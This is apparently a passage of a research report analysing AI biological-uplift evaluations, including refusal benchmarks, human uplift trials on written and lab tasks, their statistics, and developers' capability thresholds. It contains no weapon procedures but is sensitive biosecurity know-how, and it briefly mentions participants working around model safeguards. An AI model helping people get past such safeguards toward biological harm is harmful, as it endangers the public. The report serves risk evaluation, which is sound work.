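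Beam's scores on the knowledge tests were mostly unremarkable. It ranked eighth of 13 in molecular biology and on World-Class Biology, and tied for third in virology. It had the highest score on human pathogens, but five models were within a point of each other. In chemistry it scored 62.4% on WMDP, where the others ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%. Every open-weight model in the comparison scored well above the human experts on all four biology tests, so comparing Beam with the experts instead of with other models would have made the same results look alarming.

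Beam refused 64.6% of BioTIER's hazardous prompts, second only to the open-weight model Muse Glimmer, which refused 77.1%. Both figures exceed the best open-weight result in SecureBio's study, 47.1%, but Reflection used different AI graders. Reflection scored GPT-oss 120B at 61.3%, about 14 points higher than SecureBio did on the same prompts, and used GPT-oss 120B as one of its three graders. If the grading inflated every model's score equally, Beam would be at about 50% on SecureBio's scale and Muse Glimmer at about 63%. Open-weight models' default refusals have probably improved since SecureBio's study, but by less than the difference between the reported scores.

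Reflection also ran a trial with 20 people who had at most an undergraduate degree and no science or engineering education beyond school. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, without knowing which model they had. Each had five hours to write a plan for a hypothetical biological weapons task, with only the assigned model for help. A specialist scored the plans against 14 weighted criteria.

The average score was 0.4 for Beam users and 6.6 for Kimi K3 users, but nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, and without that person the Kimi average would be about 1.1. Reflection interprets the results as a slight safety advantage for Beam and concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift.

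The trial can't support the second conclusion, because no group worked without a model. The Kimi group's 6.6 points would all be uplift if people with only the internet would have averaged zero, but if they would have averaged 10, both models lowered scores. The sample is also too small to rule out rare successes. None of the ten Beam users wrote a strong plan, but the true chance of a user writing one could still be as high as about 26%.

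There is a reasonable case for Reflection's choice of comparison. Kimi K3 is already public and would remain so if Beam were kept private. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a release adds little risk if it only repeats what people can already get cheaply elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a high-level consensus that decisions about openness should depend on marginal risk. Comparing Beam with the internet of 2021 would attribute to Beam help that other developers released long before.

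The objection to comparing a new model with existing ones is that the baseline rises with every release. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts such comparisons as useful but warns against relying on them alone, because the total risk could grow exponentially. Suppose a developer treats a gain of up to three points over the best open-weight model as immaterial. After ten releases, the best open-weight model could be 30 points better even though no single release counted as material. Releasing a dangerous model by mistake would also raise the baseline and make the next one easier to justify.

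Comparing test scores can also miss changes in cost. Reflection says Beam needs only a quarter to a third of the computing power that many models of its class need to run. A model that is no more capable than its rivals but much cheaper to run could give more people access to the same help.

The rising baseline seems a decisive reason not to use open-weight models as the only comparison, especially for a release that nobody can reverse. It is not a reason to drop them altogether. Reflection could have kept Kimi K3 in its trial and added a group with only internet access.

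## Trials with people on written and computer tasks

A full uplift trial, unlike Reflection's, includes a group that works without a model. Researchers have run such trials since 2023. In many of them, participants write a plan or a laboratory protocol, or answer difficult questions, because these tasks are quicker, cheaper and safer than laboratory work.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers first decide whose uplift to measure and recruit people to match. For *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Because the tasks were sensitive, everyone had to pass a criminal background check and sign a confidentiality agreement.

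Researchers then randomly choose who gets the model. Otherwise, the more able or motivated people might end up in one group, and their advantage would look like an effect of the model. OpenAI randomly split the experts and the students in half. One half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4.

Researchers also choose which version of the model to provide and how to keep the control group from using AI. In OpenAI's trial, the experts used a helpful-only GPT-4, and the students used the ordinary version with safeguards. Any use of AI, including the AI features of search engines, disqualified a control participant. A supervisor also watched the experts' screens. Participants had up to five hours for five written tasks, and all but two finished.

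Specialists then score the work against a rubric, ideally without knowing who had the model. A grader who expects the model to help might otherwise score its users more generously. This blinding is imperfect because people with a model tend to write longer answers, which an experienced grader may notice.

Finally, the researchers estimate the uplift and its uncertainty:

uplift = average score with the model − average score without it

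standard error = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀)

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of people with and without the model, and s₁ and s₀ measure how much scores vary within each group. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, or slightly more when the groups are small. Halving its width takes four times as many people.

### The two trials of 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND trial that used two unnamed models from the summer of 2023. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers. Each team had seven weeks, and each member up to 80 hours, to write a plan for one of four scenarios. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, a second also had one of the models, and a third had the internet and the other model.

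Four biologists and four security specialists scored the plans on a scale from 1 to 9. The main measure was the geometric mean of a plan's biological and operational scores, because an attack would need both parts to work. One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, which gives √(1.25 × 4.50) = 2.37. The ordinary average would be 2.88.

The internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and the teams with a model averaged 3.30. The difference of −0.22 was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). The published team scores give a standard error of about 0.46 and a 95% interval from roughly −1.2 to +0.8. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large benefit from those models, but it could easily have missed a gain of half a point.

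Safeguards probably reduced the benefit. One of the two models refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to search engines. Mouton and colleagues also found that the make-up of a team seemed to matter more than access to a model. Two extra teams with little experience of biology or language models scored only 2.12 and 1.25, despite having a model. A third extra team, skilled at getting past safeguards, scored 5.24, the highest of all 15, mainly because it read scientific papers carefully. Its plan also did not go through the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

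OpenAI found small gains from access to GPT-4. On a 10-point scale, average accuracy rose by 0.88 for experts and 0.25 for students, and completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41. The gains in completeness may partly reflect GPT-4's long answers. Participants with the model were no faster and did not find the tasks easier.

None of these differences was statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. OpenAI compared the groups on five measures for each of five tasks. With 25 comparisons, about one would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance, so a Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by 25, to 0.002. If OpenAI had tested only total accuracy, the gain would have been significant. Walsh (2024) reports in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the study's critics objected mainly to this correction.

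The critics have a point, since total accuracy is the obvious main outcome. But choosing the main outcome after seeing the data would be no better. Researchers can avoid the dispute by naming one main outcome before the trial starts.

The gap between 0.88 and 0.25 could come from either the participants' training or the version of the model, so the results also do not show that experts gain more than students. The experts had the helpful-only model, while the students spent time trying to work around safeguards. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal or a technical error, compared with 1% of the experts'.

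Accuracy scores also gave participants who missed an early step no credit for later steps that depended on it. This makes sense for a procedure that fails if any step is missing, but Walsh points out that someone who made one early mistake could score about the same as someone who knew nothing. If a newer model helped people with only the later steps, their scores might not change.

### Anthropic's trials in 2025 and 2026

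Anthropic has run several trials on successive models. In the first type, people drafted a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven AI companies, lists one such trial from Anthropic and none from the other six. Groups of 8 to 10 people, hired through outside contractors, had up to two days to draft their plans. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

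The second type gives a longer record. Biologists with doctorates or equivalent training write a full laboratory protocol for reconstructing a virus that is difficult to work with. Graders score the protocol from 0 to 1 and count how many of 18 critical failures it contains. Any one of these would probably make the whole procedure fail.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 covers three models, and the later cards add Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. In the table, the control score is the average score divided by the uplift ratio, and a dash means the figure is not in Anthropic's written results.

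| Model | Days allowed | Average score with model | Uplift ratio | Implied control score | Critical failures (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | 0.403 | 1.32 | 0.31 | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 0.498 | 1.82 | 0.27 | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 0.668 | 1.97 | 0.34 | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0.52 | – | – | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 | – | – | – | 4.3 |

Uplift rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 by both measures. The ratio of assisted to control scores rose sharply and then more slowly, from 1.32 to 1.82 to 1.97, while the difference between them rose steadily, from about 0.10 to 0.22 to 0.33.

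Participants in the Opus 4.5 trial had twice as many days as those in the Opus 4 trial. The assisted score rose by 0.17 between the two trials and the control score by about 0.07, so more than a third of the apparent improvement could come from the extra time or from different participants.

Opus 4.6 broke the trend, as its users scored lower and made more critical failures than Opus 4.5 users, though they had one day less. In reporting this, Anthropic gives the Opus 4.5 results as a score of 0.61 and 5.6 failures, while the earlier card gave 0.668 and 5.8. Regrading could explain the difference. If the control score stayed the same, the revised score would lower the Opus 4.5 ratio from 1.97 to 1.80, slightly below the Opus 4 ratio.

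Anthropic also ran a trial of creative biology with Opus 4.6. Twenty molecular biologists with doctorates had up to 20 hours over three days to write reports on novel biological workflows, some with the model and some with only the internet. Those with the model scored about twice as high. Scores did not differ significantly between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and graders did not broadly judge any plan as highly creative or likely to succeed.

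Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives the fullest description of the virus protocol trial. Participants had 16 hours to write a protocol. Six had only the internet, ten had Opus 4.6 and twelve had a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview. The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the internet-only group, averaging 4.3 critical failures per protocol. Its best protocol had two, as did the best one written with Opus 4.6. No participant produced a complete protocol.

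If the 18 possible failures were independent and equally likely, an average of 4.3 failures per protocol would mean that fewer than 1 protocol in 100 avoided them all. An average of 1.8, which Anthropic now treats as notable, would mean that about 15 in 100 did. Anthropic's previous threshold was 4.5, which the Mythos Preview group would have met.

Anthropic's written results give averages without margins of error. If protocols within a group typically differed by two failures, the margin on the difference between two groups of ten would be about 1.9 failures. The fall from 6.6 failures with Opus 4.6 to 4.3 with Mythos Preview would exceed that margin, but the rise from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 and the fall of 1.3 from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview would not. Progress over the two releases since Opus 4.5 is therefore less certain than the latest step alone suggests.

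The comparison with Opus 4.6 also has weaknesses. The Opus 4.6 average of 6.6 is the same as in the earlier card, so Anthropic probably reused data from the earlier trial instead of randomly assigning people to the two models in a single trial. Anthropic also specifies the helpful-only version for Mythos Preview but not for Opus 4.6. If the Opus 4.6 users encountered refusals, part of the gap is due to safeguards.

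Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five protocols as an agent, with extra tools and no participant. These averaged 4.0 failures, slightly fewer than the protocols written by biologists using the model. With only five runs, the difference could be chance, but the result is no evidence that the biologists added much to what the model could do alone.

In a separate exercise, ten biologists used Mythos Preview for up to 16 hours to plan a hypothetical catastrophe. Graders found technical gaps even in the best plans and judged the results consistent with those from earlier models. Anthropic does not describe a comparison group that worked without the model, so this exercise cannot measure uplift over using the internet alone.

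### Novices with several models

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices could use models to answer questions that are hard even for specialists. SecureBio and the data company Scale AI ran the study with 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The participants worked on eight task sets, including the Virology Capabilities Test, LAB-Bench and two sets of longer computer tasks. Time limits ranged from 1.5 hours for a question to 13 hours for the longest task.

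People with models were right more than 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for people with only the internet. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times the accuracy, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. However, they label the interval an odds ratio, which fits the two percentages better. A rise from 5% to 18% is large by either measure, but it multiplies the odds by about 4.2 and the accuracy by only 3.6.

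| Task set | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | – |
| Human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average) |
| Molecular biology | – | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | – | 42.2% | – | 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 27.8% | – | 21.1% (best), 10.7% (average) |
| DNA fragment task (ABC-Bench) | 16.7% | 77.8% | – | – |
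| Long-form virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | – | – |

Novices with models did better than the control group on seven of the eight sets. The exception was long-form virology, where everyone received the key scientific paper at the start. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this removed much of the searching that a model would have helped with. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions for that task, so its result is weak evidence for or against a benefit from models.

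Assisted novices outscored experts on three of the four question sets with an expert baseline, but the time limits differed. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes on the virology, pathogen and molecular biology questions. Experts given the same time might have outscored the assisted novices. Comparing assisted novices with other novices is much fairer.

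Models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On molecular biology questions, the models' scores were nearly twice as high. Some of that gap arises because the novices were compared with the best single model, when they had a choice of models and could not know which was strongest. But novices also overruled good advice, and Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. On Humanity's Last Exam, however, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, novices with models beat every model alone, though some participants had found its questions online.

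The models had their ordinary safeguards, but 89.6% of participants with access gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. Some may have had difficulty without mentioning it, so this is weaker evidence than if they had reported no problem. The study's percentages also fit a total of 77 better than any total up to 57, so it probably counted some people more than once.

### Mixed designs and a changing set of models

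Zhang and colleagues used two designs. In one, ten people without science or engineering backgrounds answered the question sets over two months, with access to models on some tasks and not on others. Comparing people with themselves removes the effect of differences in ability, which is especially useful with so few participants. But something a person learned from a model on one task could help them on a later task without it, which would make the uplift look smaller.

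The other 47 participants had technical backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one long task and was randomly assigned to work with or without models. This design prevents learning from carrying over, but with about 15 people per task, each group had only seven or eight. The overall figure of 4.16 therefore combines different people, tasks and designs.

The sample was ten novices, who gave almost 400 answers to the question sets. More answers per person give a better estimate for these ten, but they don't measure how much other novices would differ from them.

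Participants could use OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among others. The researchers added Claude Opus 4 after its release halfway through the trial. Only 11% of participants used it, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results.

Letting people choose among several models is realistic, since an attacker could do the same. But the study then measures the uplift from the leading models of mid-2025 as a group and cannot attribute it to any one of them. The study could be a very useful baseline for a later group of models if researchers repeat the same tasks.

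### Why the results do not form a simple trend

The trials found no uplift from the 2023 models that RAND tested, a small uplift from GPT-4, a fourfold uplift for novices in 2025 and a twofold uplift for Anthropic's biologists later that year. The drop from fourfold to twofold doesn't necessarily mean that uplift fell, because the two groups had different baselines. The novices started from about 5%, while the biologists started from about 34% of full marks, so even a perfect protocol could not have tripled the biologists' score. In absolute terms, the biologists gained about 33 points and the novices about 12, though the two scales measure different things.

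The choice of task may also affect the ratio. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio was 1.32 in the virus protocol trial, lower than the 2.1 and 1.5 in its planning trials.

The trials also differed in their safeguards. RAND's teams faced refusals, while Anthropic's planning trials used Claude without safeguards, so any increase in uplift from RAND's result to Anthropic's would reflect fewer refusals as well as better models.

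The comparison condition also changed. Zhang and colleagues and OpenAI both barred control participants from using AI search features, but such rules do not exclude web pages that people have since written with AI. Anthropic says it measures uplift relative to the tools available in 2023, but its control group used the internet in 2026. If the internet was more helpful in 2026 than in 2023, the trial understates uplift as Anthropic defines it.

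Anthropic's virus protocol trials come closest to a series, because the type of task, the participants' level of training and the method of counting critical failures stayed broadly the same. The fall from 9.57 critical failures with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 4.3 with Mythos Preview is too large to be explained by chance or an extra day, so it is good evidence that newer models help biologists write better protocols. The results in between are too noisy to show whether progress was steady, and the trials provide no evidence about novices.

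### What a repeated trial would need to hold fixed

Mouton and colleagues recommend using more teams with more uniform skills, since differences between teams probably hid any effect of the models. Researchers cannot reuse the same participants, because those people would remember the task. Researchers could instead give each new participant a short test without a model and use the scores to adjust the results for ability.

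OpenAI chose specific tasks with fixed rubrics so that others could repeat them. Walsh adds that researchers should name the models they test, which RAND did not do, and compare why plans fail as well as how they score. A new model might correct one kind of mistake while barely changing the average score.

Mouton and colleagues warn against too much standardisation, because real attackers may not behave as the designers of a fixed test assume. New scenarios are therefore useful for finding unknown dangers, but changing the task makes it harder to compare two models. A trial could serve both purposes by keeping a core set of tasks unchanged, adding new ones, and scoring the two sets separately.

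The time limit, safeguards, tools and rules for the control group should also stay the same. If any of these changes, researchers need to retest the older model under the new conditions.

Such a trial would have to be much larger than Anthropic's. If scores had a standard deviation of 15 points and the real difference between two models were 10 points, researchers would need about 36 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it, and about 59 for the 95% chance that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. At the $100 an hour that Walsh says OpenAI paid its experts, three groups of 59 working for 16 hours would cost about $280,000, excluding grading. Each repetition also exposes a new group to sensitive information, which is partly why OpenAI kept its study to 100 people.

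## Trials with people in the laboratory

Even a large written trial cannot show whether people could carry out the plans they wrote. Someone following a correct protocol may misuse unfamiliar equipment, fail to recognise unhealthy cells or overlook an early mistake that ruins a week's work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* adds that routine laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, all of which may be missing from tests based on published figures.

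People also have trouble getting good advice out of a capable model. In the randomised study *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), models working alone identified the relevant medical conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group.

A laboratory trial tests the model's knowledge, the user's questions and the practical work together. Participants attempt harmless tasks that use some of the same techniques as dangerous ones, and researchers measure what they produce. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends tasks that stay safe even when participants make mistakes, resemble work an attacker would need to do, and are so hard that few people succeed without a model. It also recommends dividing each task into parts that participants can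 attempt even after failing the previous one, and judging success by measurements rather than observers' impressions. Finding a task that is both realistic and hard enough could take a lot of preliminary testing.

### How much protection tacit knowledge gives

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), by scientists at SecureBio, argues that people use "tacit knowledge" for skills that vary widely in difficulty. Some of it is muscle memory, some is judgement that an expert could write down but usually hasn't, and some exists only in the shared habits of a team.

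Jia and colleagues estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to run a whole procedure in the right order takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a failure that no manual describes takes years. They believe that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only the basic skills, so inexperience would do little to prevent it. As evidence that beginners can learn these skills, they cite the 7,500 students, some still at school, who enter an international genetic engineering competition each year.

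The competition shows that young people can learn laboratory skills, but its entrants work in teams, usually with mentors. Someone working alone may also have to adapt published instructions to different equipment and materials. Laboratory trials can help settle this dispute by measuring how many novices succeed without expert help and how many more succeed with a model.

### The Los Alamos pilot

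Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, ran a trial with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They randomly assigned five to use the internet alone and five to use the internet and ChatGPT o1. Each person had two attempts at a common three-day procedure with bacteria.

On the first attempt, three of the five ChatGPT users finished, compared with one of the five internet users. By the end of the second attempt, four ChatGPT users and three internet users had finished. A laboratory test then confirmed the intended product for three ChatGPT users and two internet users. If ChatGPT made no difference, a first-attempt result at least this favourable to it would occur by chance about 26% of the time.

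The researchers also helped participants who got stuck, so the results do not show what novices can do alone. Because three of the five internet users eventually finished, the ratio of the ChatGPT group's completion rate to theirs could not have exceeded 1.67.

The pilot was more useful for showing how AI advice fails in a laboratory. In early sessions, volunteers using a version of ChatGPT with video and voice often got instructions to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. The later version, o1, seemed to avoid this mistake, but its long answers slowed people down. The researchers conclude that trials should focus on describing how people use AI rather than on statistical significance. That suits a study of ten people, but describing mistakes doesn't measure how much more often novices succeed with AI.

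Gupta and colleagues list one other small laboratory study, which Anthropic ran with eight people in 2025. It found no evidence of uplift, but with so few participants it could easily have missed a substantial effect.

### Active Site's trial of 153 novices

Between June and August 2025, Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest public laboratory trial of uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and results. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. They worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

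An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Network filters blocked AI tools, including AI search summaries, for the internet-only group. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models before being assigned.

Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but received only safety training and a goal for each task. They had to find a method themselves and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

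Three of the five tasks formed the core of the trial: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus that cannot copy itself. Together they model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Before the trial began, the researchers named success on all three as the main outcome.

| Task | Succeeded with internet only | Succeeded with internet and models |
|---|---|---|
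| Handling very small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring the amount of genetic material | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The models did not improve the main outcome. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. One more success in the model group would have made the two rates almost equal.

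Models seemed to help with some individual tasks, most clearly with growing cells. People with models grew cells about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. Their higher success rate just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded with models and 63% without them (p = 0.025). However, this test was only for a benefit, and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.05. Because the researchers made several such comparisons, the evidence is suggestive rather than firm.

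When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the model group had the higher completion rate on 21. These results are not independent, since anyone who reaches a late step must have passed the earlier ones. But the pattern suggests that models helped people start tasks and get further, even when they did not finish.

Model users averaged 23 prompts a day, yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold an instrument, both of which are hard to convey in text. Between the second and eighth weeks, model users became less convinced that the models were helping, while internet users became more convinced that a model would have helped them.

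### What the results rule out

Because so few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that treats the tasks as related but not identical and allows for differences in skill between participants. The model estimates that a novice with a language model would be 1.42 times as likely as a novice without one to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and the estimate is for a single task, not the whole sequence. For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32.

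A ratio of 1 would mean that the models made no difference. The interval from 0.74 to 2.62 includes 1, so the data are compatible with no effect. They are also compatible with models reducing the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubling it, but are hard to reconcile with a fivefold or tenfold increase. If 5 in 100 novices would succeed without a model, a ratio of 2.62 would mean about 13 in 100 with one, an increase large enough to matter. The same analysis gives an 85.5% probability of some benefit, so summaries of the trial should not report "no significant effect" as "no effect".

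The trial was too small to answer its question reliably because the tasks proved harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the control group's actual success rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Outside forecasters had also expected higher success rates than the trial found. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports forecasts from 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was a success rate of 12% without models and 27% with them. Virologists were furthest off, forecasting 30% without models and 40% with them.

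A true success rate of 27% with models is very unlikely, since 4 successes among 77 people imply a rate of at most about 13%. But the forecasts imply that models would multiply the success rate by about 2.25, which is within the trial's interval. So the trial is strong evidence that forecasters overestimated how often novices would succeed, and weaker evidence that they overestimated the relative benefit of a model.

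### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

The novices in the trial may have received good advice from the models but lacked the practical skill to use it. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tested this explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by examining the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. The analysis, by SecureBio and RAND, concentrated on the DNA task, which begins with choices people can make entirely on a computer.

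Of the 77 people in the model group, 60 requested materials for this task. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. But many of those 56 had requested both right and wrong materials, and then used the wrong ones in the laboratory. In their last attempt, only 33 used the right materials, and only 29 of those also used a suitable method. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate at the practical stage was as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56).

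The higher figure may overstate novices' practical skill, because people who made the right choices on the computer may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, about half of those who requested materials made a mistake before their practical skill could affect the outcome. People with models requested materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones, because models often recommended the wrong materials, as Hong and colleagues noticed.

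This matters for later generations because a better model can avoid giving wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. If all 60 people had made the right choices and 41% of them had then succeeded, the success rate for the model group would have been about 32% instead of 16%. This estimate is generous and assumes that people follow correct advice, but it is a good reason not to apply the 2025 result to current models.

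### Writing a protocol and carrying it out

The UK AI Security Institute has studied both written and practical work. In the written study described in the opening section, models increased non-experts' odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus by a factor of 4.7. The interval, 2.8 to 7.9, is well above 1. In Active Site's trial, by contrast, the odds of completing the core tasks with models were about 0.8 times the odds without them.

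The two results are compatible. If a model raises the share of novices who can write a feasible protocol from 20% to 54%, and one in ten of those with a feasible protocol can carry it out, overall success rises from 2% to 5.4%. Both are 2.7-fold increases, but the second is much harder to detect. A trial would need about 30 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement in protocol writing, and about 480 per group for the improvement in practical success. Zhang and colleagues could detect a fourfold uplift with 57 novices partly because computer tasks produced far more scorable answers than laboratory work can.

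The UK AI Security Institute checked some AI-generated protocols in a laboratory and found them feasible. This shows that the instructions can work, but not that a novice could follow them.

In the institute's internal laboratory studies, novices with a model could complete hard practical tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The institute has not published success rates or results for a comparison group, so the size of any uplift is unknown. The link between use and success could arise because people who persist longer both ask more questions and succeed more often. In Active Site's trial, heavier use of models did not significantly predict success at growing cells.

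### Objections to Active Site's trial

Some critics think novices are the wrong people to study. Someone with partial training can ask better questions than a novice and recognise a wrong answer, and may need help with only one step. Past attackers have included trained scientists. If such people benefit from a new model before novices do, a trial with novices will detect the added risk late.

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's researchers, agrees that the trial directly covers only one kind of threat. In an article for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, he calls on researchers to start piloting trials with experts. Experts are hard to recruit, success at original research is hard to define, and the work needs closer oversight. Experts also differ more from one another than novices do. One remedy is to compare each expert's results under different conditions, as Zhang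 and colleagues did with some of their novices.

Safeguards probably did little to hold the models back, contrary to another objection, because the developers had switched off the safety classifiers for the trial. The paper does not describe the models as helpful-only versions, so some trained refusals may have remained, but the tasks were ordinary laboratory work, which is unlikely to trigger refusals.

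The restrictions on other help are a more serious limitation. Participants could read online forums but could not post questions, use email or messaging apps, or study the tasks outside the sessions. A real attacker might do all of these things. The restrictions do not bias the comparison, because they applied to both groups, but a model might help someone more or less if they can also ask other people. A future trial could allow both groups this kind of help and still vary only the model.

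Other features made success easier than it would be in reality. The trial supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and let people do the tasks separately. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that participants could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project alone.

The participants may also have used AI poorly. Four in ten people in the model group never uploaded an image, although a model can comment on a photograph of cells or equipment. METR points out that a trial measures both what the model can do and how well people use it, so the result may understate what more practised users could achieve. The trial provides limited evidence on this question, because people who uploaded more images were no more likely to grow cells successfully.

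### Models change faster than trials

Participants got access to GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, two weeks before the trial ended, and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. By then they had done most of their work with older models. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, almost six months after the last session. The reanalysis of the conversations followed in November, when the models in the trial were well over a year old.

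Much of the delay comes before anyone enters the laboratory. Four people worked on the trial for more than a year, designing and testing tasks, obtaining ethical approval and recruiting participants. The trial cost $1.9 million, which METR's article compares with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. But a question-based test is much cheaper to repeat on a new model.

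Righetti accepts that nobody can run such a trial before every release. He proposes running one about every six months, testing several models together, and using the results to check whether the cheaper tests in between are reliable. He limits the proposal to releases that developers can reverse, which excludes open-weight models.

The Los Alamos researchers also suggest saving time by using large trials to find the exact points where AI helps or misleads people, then turning those points into tests for later models. Rodriguez and colleagues did something similar by comparing 2025 and 2026 models on the decisions that novices had struggled with. Within days of a newer model's release, such a test can show whether it gives better advice, but not whether a novice would understand and follow it.

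No published laboratory trial appears to have tested 2026 models or measured uplift among experts. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. Active Site intends to repeat its trial and possibly extend the method to people with doctoral training. After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters in the study by Parry and colleagues expected 7% of novices with models to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. They made these forecasts before the reanalysis showed how much bad advice had contributed to the failures, so the forecasts may be too low.

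A repeat trial of the same size could easily miss a real change. If 6.6% of people succeed without a model and 15% succeed with one, researchers would need about 210 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could get more information from fewer people by choosing as the main outcome an intermediate step that about half the participants complete, because differences are easier to detect near that rate.

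## How developers judge each new model

A developer must choose the safeguards for a new model before releasing it. Laboratory trials take far too long to inform that choice, so developers have to rely on quicker evidence. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry report, describes the procedures developers use to determine whether a model has abilities that could endanger public safety. For chemistry and biology, developers usually end by judging whether the model has crossed a capability threshold.

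### Thresholds at three companies

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and then use, known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The second, CB-2, covers new weapons, for which the main barrier today is a shortage of experts. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist for the whole project, from designing the weapon to using it.

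CB-2 is about whether a model can replace people, not just help them as in CB-1, so a model can help a skilled team a great deal and still fall short of CB-2. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was below CB-2 but that, without safeguards, it could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Successive models could therefore provide more and more uplift to experts while all staying below CB-2.

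OpenAI calls its threshold for novices and known threats High, and its threshold for experts and new threats Critical. A model can also reach Critical by completing the whole process without human involvement. CB-2 requires a model to be able to do an excellent specialist's job, whereas a model might meet OpenAI's condition for experts just by supplying the one idea such a specialist lacked.

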